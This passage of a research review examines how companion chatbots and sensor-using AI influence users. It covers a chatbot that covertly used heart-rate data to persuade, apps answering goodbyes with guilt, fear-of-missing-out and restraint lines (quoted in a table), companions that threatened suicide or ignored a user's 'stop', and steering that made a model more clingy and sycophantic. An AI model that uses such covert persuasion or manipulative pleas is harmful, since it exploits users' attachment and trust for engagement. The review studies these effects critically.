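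Mihić Zidar and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the decoder had learned to examine a short period after a known event, and conversations have no such obvious events. The second is that judging whether a word fits a sentence may differ from judging whether a cursor is moving the right way. Surprise is also different from disagreement, because people are often surprised by things they agree with. A chatbot that treated surprise as disagreement could end up telling people only what they expect to hear.

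### Three things a loop can aim for

A feedback loop serves a preference when it works towards something the user wants and would still want after thinking about it. Zhang and colleagues aimed for this. The teacher's case shows how their system could fail to do this, but a simple remedy would be to keep the rejected pictures and let the user go back to one, perhaps with an eye-controlled switch if she cannot use her hands.

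A feedback loop can instead optimise a person's momentary reaction, whether or not they value what produces it. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generates images to move a viewer's brain response towards a chosen target. In one task, ten participants memorised a picture, and the system used their EEG to select further images, which they rated as increasingly similar to the memorised one. A separate task used their ratings of how each image made them feel. Over ten rounds, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). There is little to object to in the experiment, since the participants knew the goals and had consented. But a system that selects only for a happy reaction can choose pictures that are inaccurate or not worth looking at.

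A loop can also exploit a weakness, as the imaginary app did when it used Maya's headset to detect that she was tired and then asked her to stay. A shopping app could try one offer after another until headset readings suggested that the customer was about to give in. Its software could be much like Zhang and colleagues' loop, except that it would show offers instead of pictures and look for signs of temptation instead of satisfaction. A regulator would therefore need to know what a system is designed to achieve and who chose that goal, as well as which signals it records.

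### A chatbot that used heart rate to persuade

No published experiment seems to have used brain signals to select persuasive messages. *Engagement Estimation in Advertisement Videos with EEG* (2018) used EEG to estimate viewers' engagement with advertisements, but not to choose which ones to show. In the nearest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size while it argued against their opinions.

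The 24 participants each wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four conversations on everyday topics such as education and social media. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the sensor readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning them. In the other two, it received neither. The researchers disclosed the sensing only after the second conversation.

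While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of seven when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those with sensing and 26 per cent of those without. After the disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but how far opinions moved did not clearly change. The order of the conversations could also explain the drop in ratings, because the disclosure always came halfway through.

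The experiment does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, because it always received the readings and the instructions to adapt together. Wei and colleagues could separate their effects by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. About 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the readings, compared with 92 per cent when it did not, so it may have persuaded people partly by making more assertions instead of asking questions. The influence was hidden at first, but there is no evidence that it exploited a weakness.

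Telling people about the sensors did not make the influence easy to notice. One participant who knew about them said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Someone who can't tell how the system uses the signals can object to the sensing in general, but not to a particular reply that it shaped.

### Sensors and chatbots on sale

*MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that used data from the Oura ring, which measures heart rate. Participants' mood improved about as much with a comparison chatbot, and the researchers could not attribute changes in heart rate to the chatbot that used the ring.

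Products that connect a brain sensor to a chatbot are harder to find. *Consumer neurotech* (Bernáez Timón, 2026) lists an interface for human-AI interaction that uses the Muse EEG headband. The newsletter *consumer neurotech at CES 2026* reports that IDUN Technologies, which makes EEG earbuds, is working with AI platforms, but this is weak evidence of a finished product.

The Neurable One headphones, launched in October 2026, come close. White's *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (2026) describes 12 EEG sensors that give the wearer live feedback on focus and fatigue. According to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), the headphones cost 499 dollars, and Neurable processes the readings in the cloud and keeps them for up to 18 months unless the user asks it to delete them. Neither report mentions a built-in chatbot, but users can export their data for their own AI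 projects, so someone with a little technical skill could connect one.

Whether such a link would help the wearer depends on how reliable the readings are and whose interests the company serves. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, report doubts about how reliably consumer EEG headsets measure brain activity. They also warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards its own interests. Wei and colleagues recommend that a system show continuously when it has access to body signals and is using them to adapt its replies, and that it keep a log for independent checks. They also want users to be able to turn the adaptation off without losing the service. With a chatbot that uses brain signals, people could then keep the conversation and choose which reactions to share.

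## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Many people who chat with an AI companion type a goodbye before they close the app, so the software can detect that they are about to leave without a neural headset. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to these goodbyes and how the responses affect users.

The researchers first searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". People said goodbye in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was 11.8 per cent for 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of users said goodbye in the longest ones, so the people who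 announce their departure tend to be the most engaged. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that a company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on such a clear signal.

### 1,200 goodbyes to six apps

The researchers staged the "1,200 real farewells" described in the study's abstract. GPT-4o wrote four messages in the style of a human user, and the app replied to each. The researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "It's time for me to head out". They did this 200 times with each of six popular apps, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. The apps' replies were genuine, but the study shows only how these products treated a newcomer after four exchanges, not how they treat someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

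Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares below add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
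| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the earlier topic | 3% |

The rates differed greatly between apps. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.ai in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent. Flourish used none in 200 replies, which suggests a true rate below about 1.5 per cent in conversations like these. The study's overall figure of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish and would be 31.2 per cent with it included. Both figures weight the apps equally regardless of their number of users, so neither measures the share of real goodbyes that meet with manipulation.

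The tactics also vary in severity. Some lines, such as "You're leaving already?", are ones a host might say out of politeness. Across the five apps that used any tactics, about 8 per cent of all replies claimed that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and about 5 per cent used restraint. Excluding the milder lines as harmless would therefore give a rate much lower than 37 per cent.

### What people did after saying goodbye

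De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with US adults. The abstract reports 3,300 participants, although the final samples add up to 3,458.

In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that ran on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send one of three prepared goodbyes. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

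The table shows the average results. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
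| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The widely quoted rise of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line. The rise sounds dramatic because the baseline was low, at about one message for every four people. The same line kept people in the conversation an average of 82 seconds longer.

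These numbers are hard to apply to real apps for two reasons. First, participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and the researchers then invited them to continue if they liked. Second, the neutral reply ended the conversation, but the fear-of-missing-out reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Jessie then stopped, so participants who wanted to hear the rest had to send a message. Comparing this reply with an ordinary question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder about a recipe, would show how much of the effect came from leaving the exchange unfinished.

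### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy talking more. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five manipulative conditions, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the effect.

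These explanations are less certain than the effect, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but only measured the feelings. The second experiment supports the curiosity explanation. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 after the fear-of-missing-out line and 52 after the neutral farewell, while expected enjoyment was almost the same (57 and 58). This counts against the defence that users stayed because the app had become more fun. It does not prove that staying was bad for them, since people can value having their curiosity satisfied, as readers of detective novels do.

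The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they replied politely. One person whose chatbot had "grabbed" them offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". An app that counts messages would record that reply as engagement, although the person was still trying to leave.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, also compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, and the fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after both. But ten extra minutes is little time to form a friendship, and curiosity probably depends less on closeness than guilt does. De Freitas and colleagues accept that guilt-based pleas might work better on someone with a long attachment.

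### The most effective tactic cost companies least

In the experiment with the fictional app, restraint and emotional neglect made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Participants also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit, with average ratings of 37 and 31 out of 100, compared with 17 after a neutral farewell. The fear-of-missing-out line did not significantly increase any of these reactions. A company that dropped whatever annoyed its customers might therefore drop the first two tactics and keep the fear-of-missing-out line, which prolonged conversations most.

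In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data complicate that claim, since participants rated the line as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They seem to have noticed something and not minded much. Noticing may still help. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), which summarises the research, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate. This fits the view of Susser and colleagues that people can adjust for an influence they know about.

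### Sixteen people who dated a chatbot

The experiments lasted minutes and used a chatbot that participants had not chosen. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika, while others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

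Chen and Hiniker found that the chatbots manufactured intimacy. One ended an essay by thanking "my human partner", and the relationship began when the user asked what that meant. Another replied to a lonely traveller's photograph by recommending a nearby restaurant, supposedly remembered from a business trip. She found the restaurant and felt less lonely, even though she knew the trip was invented.

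Chatbots also appealed for care. When a student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied, in part, that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was wrong. One woman's companion asked so often whether she really loved it that she found herself swearing that she did.

Some companions violated boundaries that users had set. One woman told hers to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised and then started again. Another woman's companion would get angry and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to make peace, and then had to pay for more. On Character.ai, a companion threatened suicide when a woman suggested breaking up. The character was user-made and based on a man with a mental illness in a book she did not know.

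Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The category is older than generative AI and includes buttons that shame customers for declining an offer, and characters in children's apps that press a child to do something. The argument that led to a payment screen fits the definition especially well, because the woman's wish to repair a relationship directly produced revenue.

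Sixteen detailed accounts can establish that these things happen and show how a user experiences them over months. They can also reveal behaviour, such as the blocking, that an audit of four-message conversations would miss. But they cannot establish how common any of it is. Even in a random sample of 16, one suicide threat would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 30 per cent. Chen and Hiniker did not sample randomly. They recruited participants through online communities and contacted some because they had posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share.

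The accounts also vary. When one woman told Replika she wanted to go out and meet people, it encouraged her to go but added that she would always have it.

### Is it wrong to ask someone to stay?

Someone who picks a jealous vampire from a menu of characters presumably wants jealousy. If the vampire answered her goodbye by wishing her a calm and peaceful day, the app would spoil the story she came for. Scientific American describes the exchange as a kind of role-play between user and companion. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) argue in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* that people can know a companion is engineered and still treat it as human-like. Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to use technology, and an adult who enjoys this role-play is exercising that freedom. A rule that made every companion polite would take that choice away from her.

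This is a good defence of melodrama, but consenting to a story does not mean consenting to everything the app does during it. She can enjoy a scene in which the vampire will not let her character go without agreeing to be ignored when she has to catch a train. People who act out such scenes together can agree on a word that stops them. An app could offer a stop word too, and treat an ordinary "I'm heading off now" as coming from the user, not from her character. The woman whose companion kept making sexual remarks had said "Stop", which withdrew any consent she had given. In the audit, the apps had even less reason to assume consent, because the user had sent only four casual messages.

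Users also need a way to find out what they are consenting to. Yun and colleagues gave 22 adults a companion with conversational goals that the participants did not know about at first. When the researchers revealed the goals a month later, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend explanations that users can open when they want, which would let people who prefer the illusion leave them unopened.

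Human partners also ask people to stay, often less politely than Replika does. A friend who never minded anyone leaving would seem cold, and a mild protest can be a compliment. Some of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues count as manipulative would seem ordinary coming from a person. But a friend, like Maya's, can give a true reason to stay, whereas an app that says "I need you" gives a false one if the software has no needs. Knowing that it is software may not protect the user. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology tells Karpas that very few users mistake a chatbot for a human, but that knowing the difference does not change how their brains respond. She thinks laws that only require reminders that a chatbot is not human miss the problem.

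Perhaps the best reply to the experiments is that the effect was tiny. The emotional-neglect line gained Jessie 26 seconds, and many television programmes end with a more effective hook. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming.

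If the strongest tactic added 82 seconds to one conversation every day, it would take about eight hours a year. Few people would want a law against that, but some participants stayed much longer than average. Nobody knows whether repetition weakens the effect, as users learn to ignore the tactic, or strengthens it, as they grow attached. The experiments also excluded the most important case, in which a lonely, long-attached user tries to leave for good. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her companion after her exams, and its farewell made her second-guess the decision. A successful plea would have prolonged her use by months.

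The evidence so far justifies a modest remedy, such as requiring an app to accept a clear goodbye unless the user has chosen otherwise, but not a ban on companion apps or possessive characters.

### Design or training?

A companion app may plead with users to stay because its developer instructed the model to delay departures. Otherwise, the pleading could come from training that rewards long conversations or from imitation of human writing, the two sources Carroll and colleagues describe. On apps such as Character.ai, where users create the characters, another user may have written the clingy character. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, attributes the risks of chatbots to both the underlying models and designers' choices.

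Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave. De Freitas and colleagues also take it as support for their assumption that an app behaves differently when its makers aim at wellness instead of at keeping users. But the record doesn't show that the other companies chose to act differently, because Flourish differs from them in several ways. It focuses on mental health, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit.

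The other apps do not fit a simple commercial explanation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet the first two had the highest rates of manipulation and Chai had the lowest of the five. User-made characters cannot fully explain the tactics either, since Replika offers a single companion of its own and still used them in 31 per cent of replies. The student's experience with ChatGPT suggests that a general-purpose model can produce similar appeals without a companion company behind it, although his own requests may have shaped its personality.

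Access to the companies' systems would help to show why the apps resist goodbyes. An instruction to keep users from leaving would be direct evidence of design. If there were none, researchers could send the same goodbyes to the underlying model without the app's instructions, and to versions saved before and after the company trained it for engagement. If 10 per cent of replies urged the user to stay before that training and 50 per cent did afterwards, the training would be the likely cause, whether or not anyone had intended the effect. If the rate was already 50 per cent beforehand, imitation of human writing would be a more plausible cause.

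Records of product tests could show what the company knew. Companies often give different versions of an app to different users and keep the more successful one. If a team measured how long users stayed after saying goodbye, saw that pleading made them stay longer, and kept the pleading in the app, it would have chosen the tactic even if no employee wrote the messages.

Outsiders can learn less, but they could give every app the same character description and compare the replies. They could also check whether a companion is equally clingy in the middle of a conversation. A sudden increase in clinginess at the goodbye would be suspicious but not conclusive, because lovers in fiction also plead mostly when they part.

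Some companies may have given the matter no thought. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how users cope with losing a companion, found that no major platform had deliberately designed how these relationships end. But the audit results have been public since August 2025, and a company can repeat the test on its own app in an afternoon, so the owners of an app that still pleads with departing users can no longer say they had no way of knowing.

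## A month with a chatbot built to seek a relationship

The experiments on goodbyes lasted minutes, so people had little time to grow attached to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to one every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship. People with the more relationship-seeking versions found them less engaging as the weeks passed, but felt sadder when the conversations ended.

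### Making a chatbot warmer by degrees

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can produce the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer. It acts as a direction, so adding it pushes the model towards some trait and subtracting it pushes the model away:

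new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how hard the push is. At zero, the model behaves as usual.

To find a vector for relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had a distant reply and a warm one, in which the chatbot might joke, confide, simulate emotion or claim experiences of its own. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. The researchers then made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ ranging from −1 (most distant) to +1 (warmest).

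The experiment steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be warm, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted models that relied on instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. That stability suits an experiment, but in a commercial companion it would prevent users from making the model less clingy by asking.

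The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5. Some of users' apparent response to warmth may therefore be a response to agreement.

Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes a day. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations. A comparison group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered further questions. The researchers randomly assigned the versions, topics and memory within each group, but they did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence.

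### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed each week with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

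The table compares the versions with positive λ to those with negative λ. All scales run from 0 to 100. Unless a row names a session, each number is for the whole month or the end of it.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 points |
| Helpful | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points |
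| Feeling understood | 10.3 points |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 points |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

The warm versions' engagement advantage shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people getting used to the distant versions. Meanwhile, separation distress rose in every condition, and faster with warmer versions.

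Excitement fades in good marriages too, so its decline alone would be no cause for concern. Kirk and colleagues are more worried because people also came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and this happened faster with the warmer versions. They argue that in a healthy friendship, understanding deepens as the novelty wears off.

The comparison with addiction needs some caution. Even in the last session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and being sad that something pleasant is ending is different from craving it. The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and their distress had gone up or down. Over time, 23 per cent liked the chatbot less but grew more distressed at parting, a pattern the researchers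 call a signal of "dependency formation". About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 given a relationship-seeking chatbot that discussed emotional topics instead of a relationship-avoiding one that discussed politics. But the main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking fell slightly and whose distress rose slightly.

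Participants' behaviour at the end is harder to dismiss as a quirk of a questionnaire. The researchers told them that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation, which took extra time and earned no extra pay. Forty-four per cent stayed to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session group, which puts that group's rate at roughly 28 per cent. Politeness may account for many of the farewells, but it can't easily explain why they were more common than in the single-session group. Warmth alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the most distant version of the chatbot also drew many goodbyes, and the average difference between warm and distant versions was not significant.

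### The strongest effect was at half strength

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the demand for future companionship all rose with λ up to 0.5 and then fell. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and grew less attached to it, perhaps because software that gushes and reminisces about its life seems creepy.

Kirk and colleagues then had another AI model score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Scores rose by nearly a point a year, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. The comparison is rough because it relies on single replies, and attachment may peak at a different λ in larger models than it did in Llama. Still, it suggests ordinary assistants had moved some way towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

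A company could reach that setting without trying to make users attached. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and a warm model's advantage is greatest in the first conversation. A developer that picked the version users found most engaging would also pick the one they became most attached to.

### A better mood, but no better health

After each conversation, people's mood was about 2.5 points better with the warm versions, though this advantage shrank over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, emotional health and social health, and found no lasting benefit in either. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are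 narrow, so the trial would probably have detected even a modest average effect. It doesn't show how relationship-seeking affects unusually vulnerable people, or what happens after a year.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, people who debated policy had better emotional health, while those who discussed emotional topics had about the same. The difference may therefore reflect a benefit from debating policy rather than harm from discussing emotions, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

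Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it did not. Yet memory had no effect on their health or on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and it moved their ratings only three points closer to seeing the chatbot as a friend. Even when the chatbot had no memory, participants rated the memory of relationship-seeking versions 13 points higher than that of distant ones. They apparently took warmth as a sign that the chatbot knew them. If so, a company can gain some of the trust involved in intimate access without remembering anything the user disclosed.

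### Why studies of loneliness disagree

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment written for governments, finds mixed evidence on whether AI companions make people more or less lonely. Results from individual trials also conflict, partly because the trials compare chatbots with different things.

The most encouraging results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and other researchers. Participants who talked to a chatbot every day for a week reported less loneliness after the conversations than before, by an average of 7.6 points from a starting level of 36.6. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's research magazine, a single 15-minute chat relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. But loneliness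 also declined over the week in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report the least encouraging results in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led to more dinners alone. People still enjoyed the chats, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which gives the sample size as 12,365. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes prolong rumination and make a person less inclined to call somebody.

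These findings are compatible, because someone can feel less lonely after every chat and still be lonelier at the end of the month if the chats replace evenings with friends.

| Study | Participants | Length | What the chatbot was compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Adults in an online study | 1 week | The minutes before each chat, and no chatbot | Lower after chats |
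| UBC News | 296 new university students | 2 weeks | Texting another student, or a one-sentence diary | Lower only with the student |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Warmer or more distant versions | No clear effect on social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
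| Zhao and colleagues | 625 active ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI, against one day | Lower without AI |

The student trial described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) sets a demanding standard for chatbots, because new students are surrounded by possible friends and texting one of them could lead to a real friendship. A widower who has trouble leaving the house has fewer such chances, and his alternative to a chatbot may be television. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

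The French study lacked a diary group like the one in the student trial. Fréget and colleagues' participants who used AI also spent time each day on their own concerns, and keeping a diary for a month might have made some of them feel lonelier too. A third group that wrote about the same subjects without AI would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial that most resembles Kirk and colleagues' in design. In that trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), participants were assigned to a text, neutral-voice or engaging-voice version of ChatGPT and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the version nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence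 or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness might have led to heavier use. Because every group had ChatGPT, the trial could not test whether having it was better or worse than not having it.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. More social use of chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. These results could reflect a vicious circle, or they could differ because the two measures capture different things.

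A chatbot may crowd out other people even when the user isn't attached to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people who mostly used AI for practical tasks stop using it for two weeks. During that time, participants saw more people in person and asked others for help with things they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, they were still less lonely than the control group. Asking a colleague for help with a spreadsheet can also lead to lunch together, and people lose that opportunity when they ask a chatbot because it is faster.

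Together, the trials make it hard to recommend a daily chat with AI as a general remedy for loneliness. They provide less evidence about people who have sought out an AI companion and value it, because most assigned chatbots to volunteers who had not asked for one.

### When attachment helps someone think

People can be attached to others and still have mental autonomy. Most of us think better with friends whose opinions we trust, and a woman doesn't lose her autonomy because she would miss her sister. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that attachment to an AI can be meaningful and harmless. They think reliance becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or reduces autonomy. The signs include finding it difficult to stop, leaving important judgments to the chatbot and increasingly putting it before other people.

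They looked for signs of overreliance in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. These signs appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, and visible harm appeared in 10.5 per cent. Most conversations with a sign of overreliance therefore showed no harm, though harm outside the chat could easily go unrecorded. Many histories were also too short to show how a habit develops. Among participants with usable timestamps, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

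"Autonomy-reducing" is the part of the definition that most needs explaining. Suppose a shy man practises a difficult conversation with his companion and then has it with his brother. He may depend on the companion and be fond of it, but it has helped him do something he had decided to do. If he instead asks it every evening whether his brother really likes him, and gradually stops forming his own opinion, he has begun to replace his judgment with the companion's answers, though he could be just as fond of it and spend just as many hours chatting as in the first case.

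The separation of liking and wanting is another reason for concern. A person who keeps returning to something she enjoys less and that does her no good may be acting on a desire she would reject if she thought about it. She might also endorse that desire. People visit elderly relatives more out of attachment than pleasure, and are glad they do. Her autonomy depends on whether she can step back and ask if she wants this relationship, and whether her answer would change what she does.

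False beliefs, such as the belief that the chatbot would suffer if she left, can distort that answer. Relationship-seeking versions made participants about five points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, although most still did not believe it. These participants had spent a month with software that simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, and nobody had given them an argument that AI is conscious.

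A harder problem is that the warm versions made people want more AI companionship in future, although a single session had no such effect a month later. Changing what people want is not wrong in itself, since piano lessons also create a taste for more piano. But piano pupils know that they are cultivating a taste, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants could not see the value of λ. Letting users set the warmth themselves would respect cognitive liberty, and some companies already offer a choice of personalities. However, this may not reduce attachment, since many users would choose a setting close to the one that maximised it. Kirk and Summerfield's *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* argues that AI systems should balance immediate well-being against long-term autonomy and human relationships, which a warmth setting alone cannot do.

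### When the company changes the companion

The operator of a companion chatbot can also change λ, or make an equivalent change, for every user overnight. Luka, the company behind Replika, made a similar change in February 2023 when it removed erotic role-play from the app. Characters that had played users' lovers began rejecting their advances. Vice reported that users were in crisis over the sudden rejection. Luka restored the feature the following month, but only for people who had joined before the change.

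The users had consented to a relationship with a particular character and had no say when it changed. Because they were attached to that character, Luka could hurt them with an ordinary product decision, without sending a manipulative message. Their attachment also put them in a weak position to object, because leaving Replika meant leaving their partner, whereas a customer who dislikes a calendar update can switch to another calendar.

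Many people had formed relationships with GPT-4o, although it was a general-purpose model. OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the period between the replacement and the retirement, using more than 41,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. Participants found changes by the platform more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to recover their companion's old personality, and others moved the companion to another company's model.

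Yet OpenAI had good reasons to change GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues describe it as unusually sycophantic, and OpenAI had called its persona "overly flattering or agreeable". If flattery was part of what made users attached, keeping the model unchanged for their sake would have preserved the influence that was hardest for them to judge. A provider must be able to correct a model that encourages delusions or self-harm, even if some users love it. The same power would allow a company to make a companion act needier before a subscription expires, or to charge for the return of a personality it had taken away. When OpenAI limited GPT-4o to subscribers, attached users had to pay to keep using it, though the company may not have meant to exploit their attachment.

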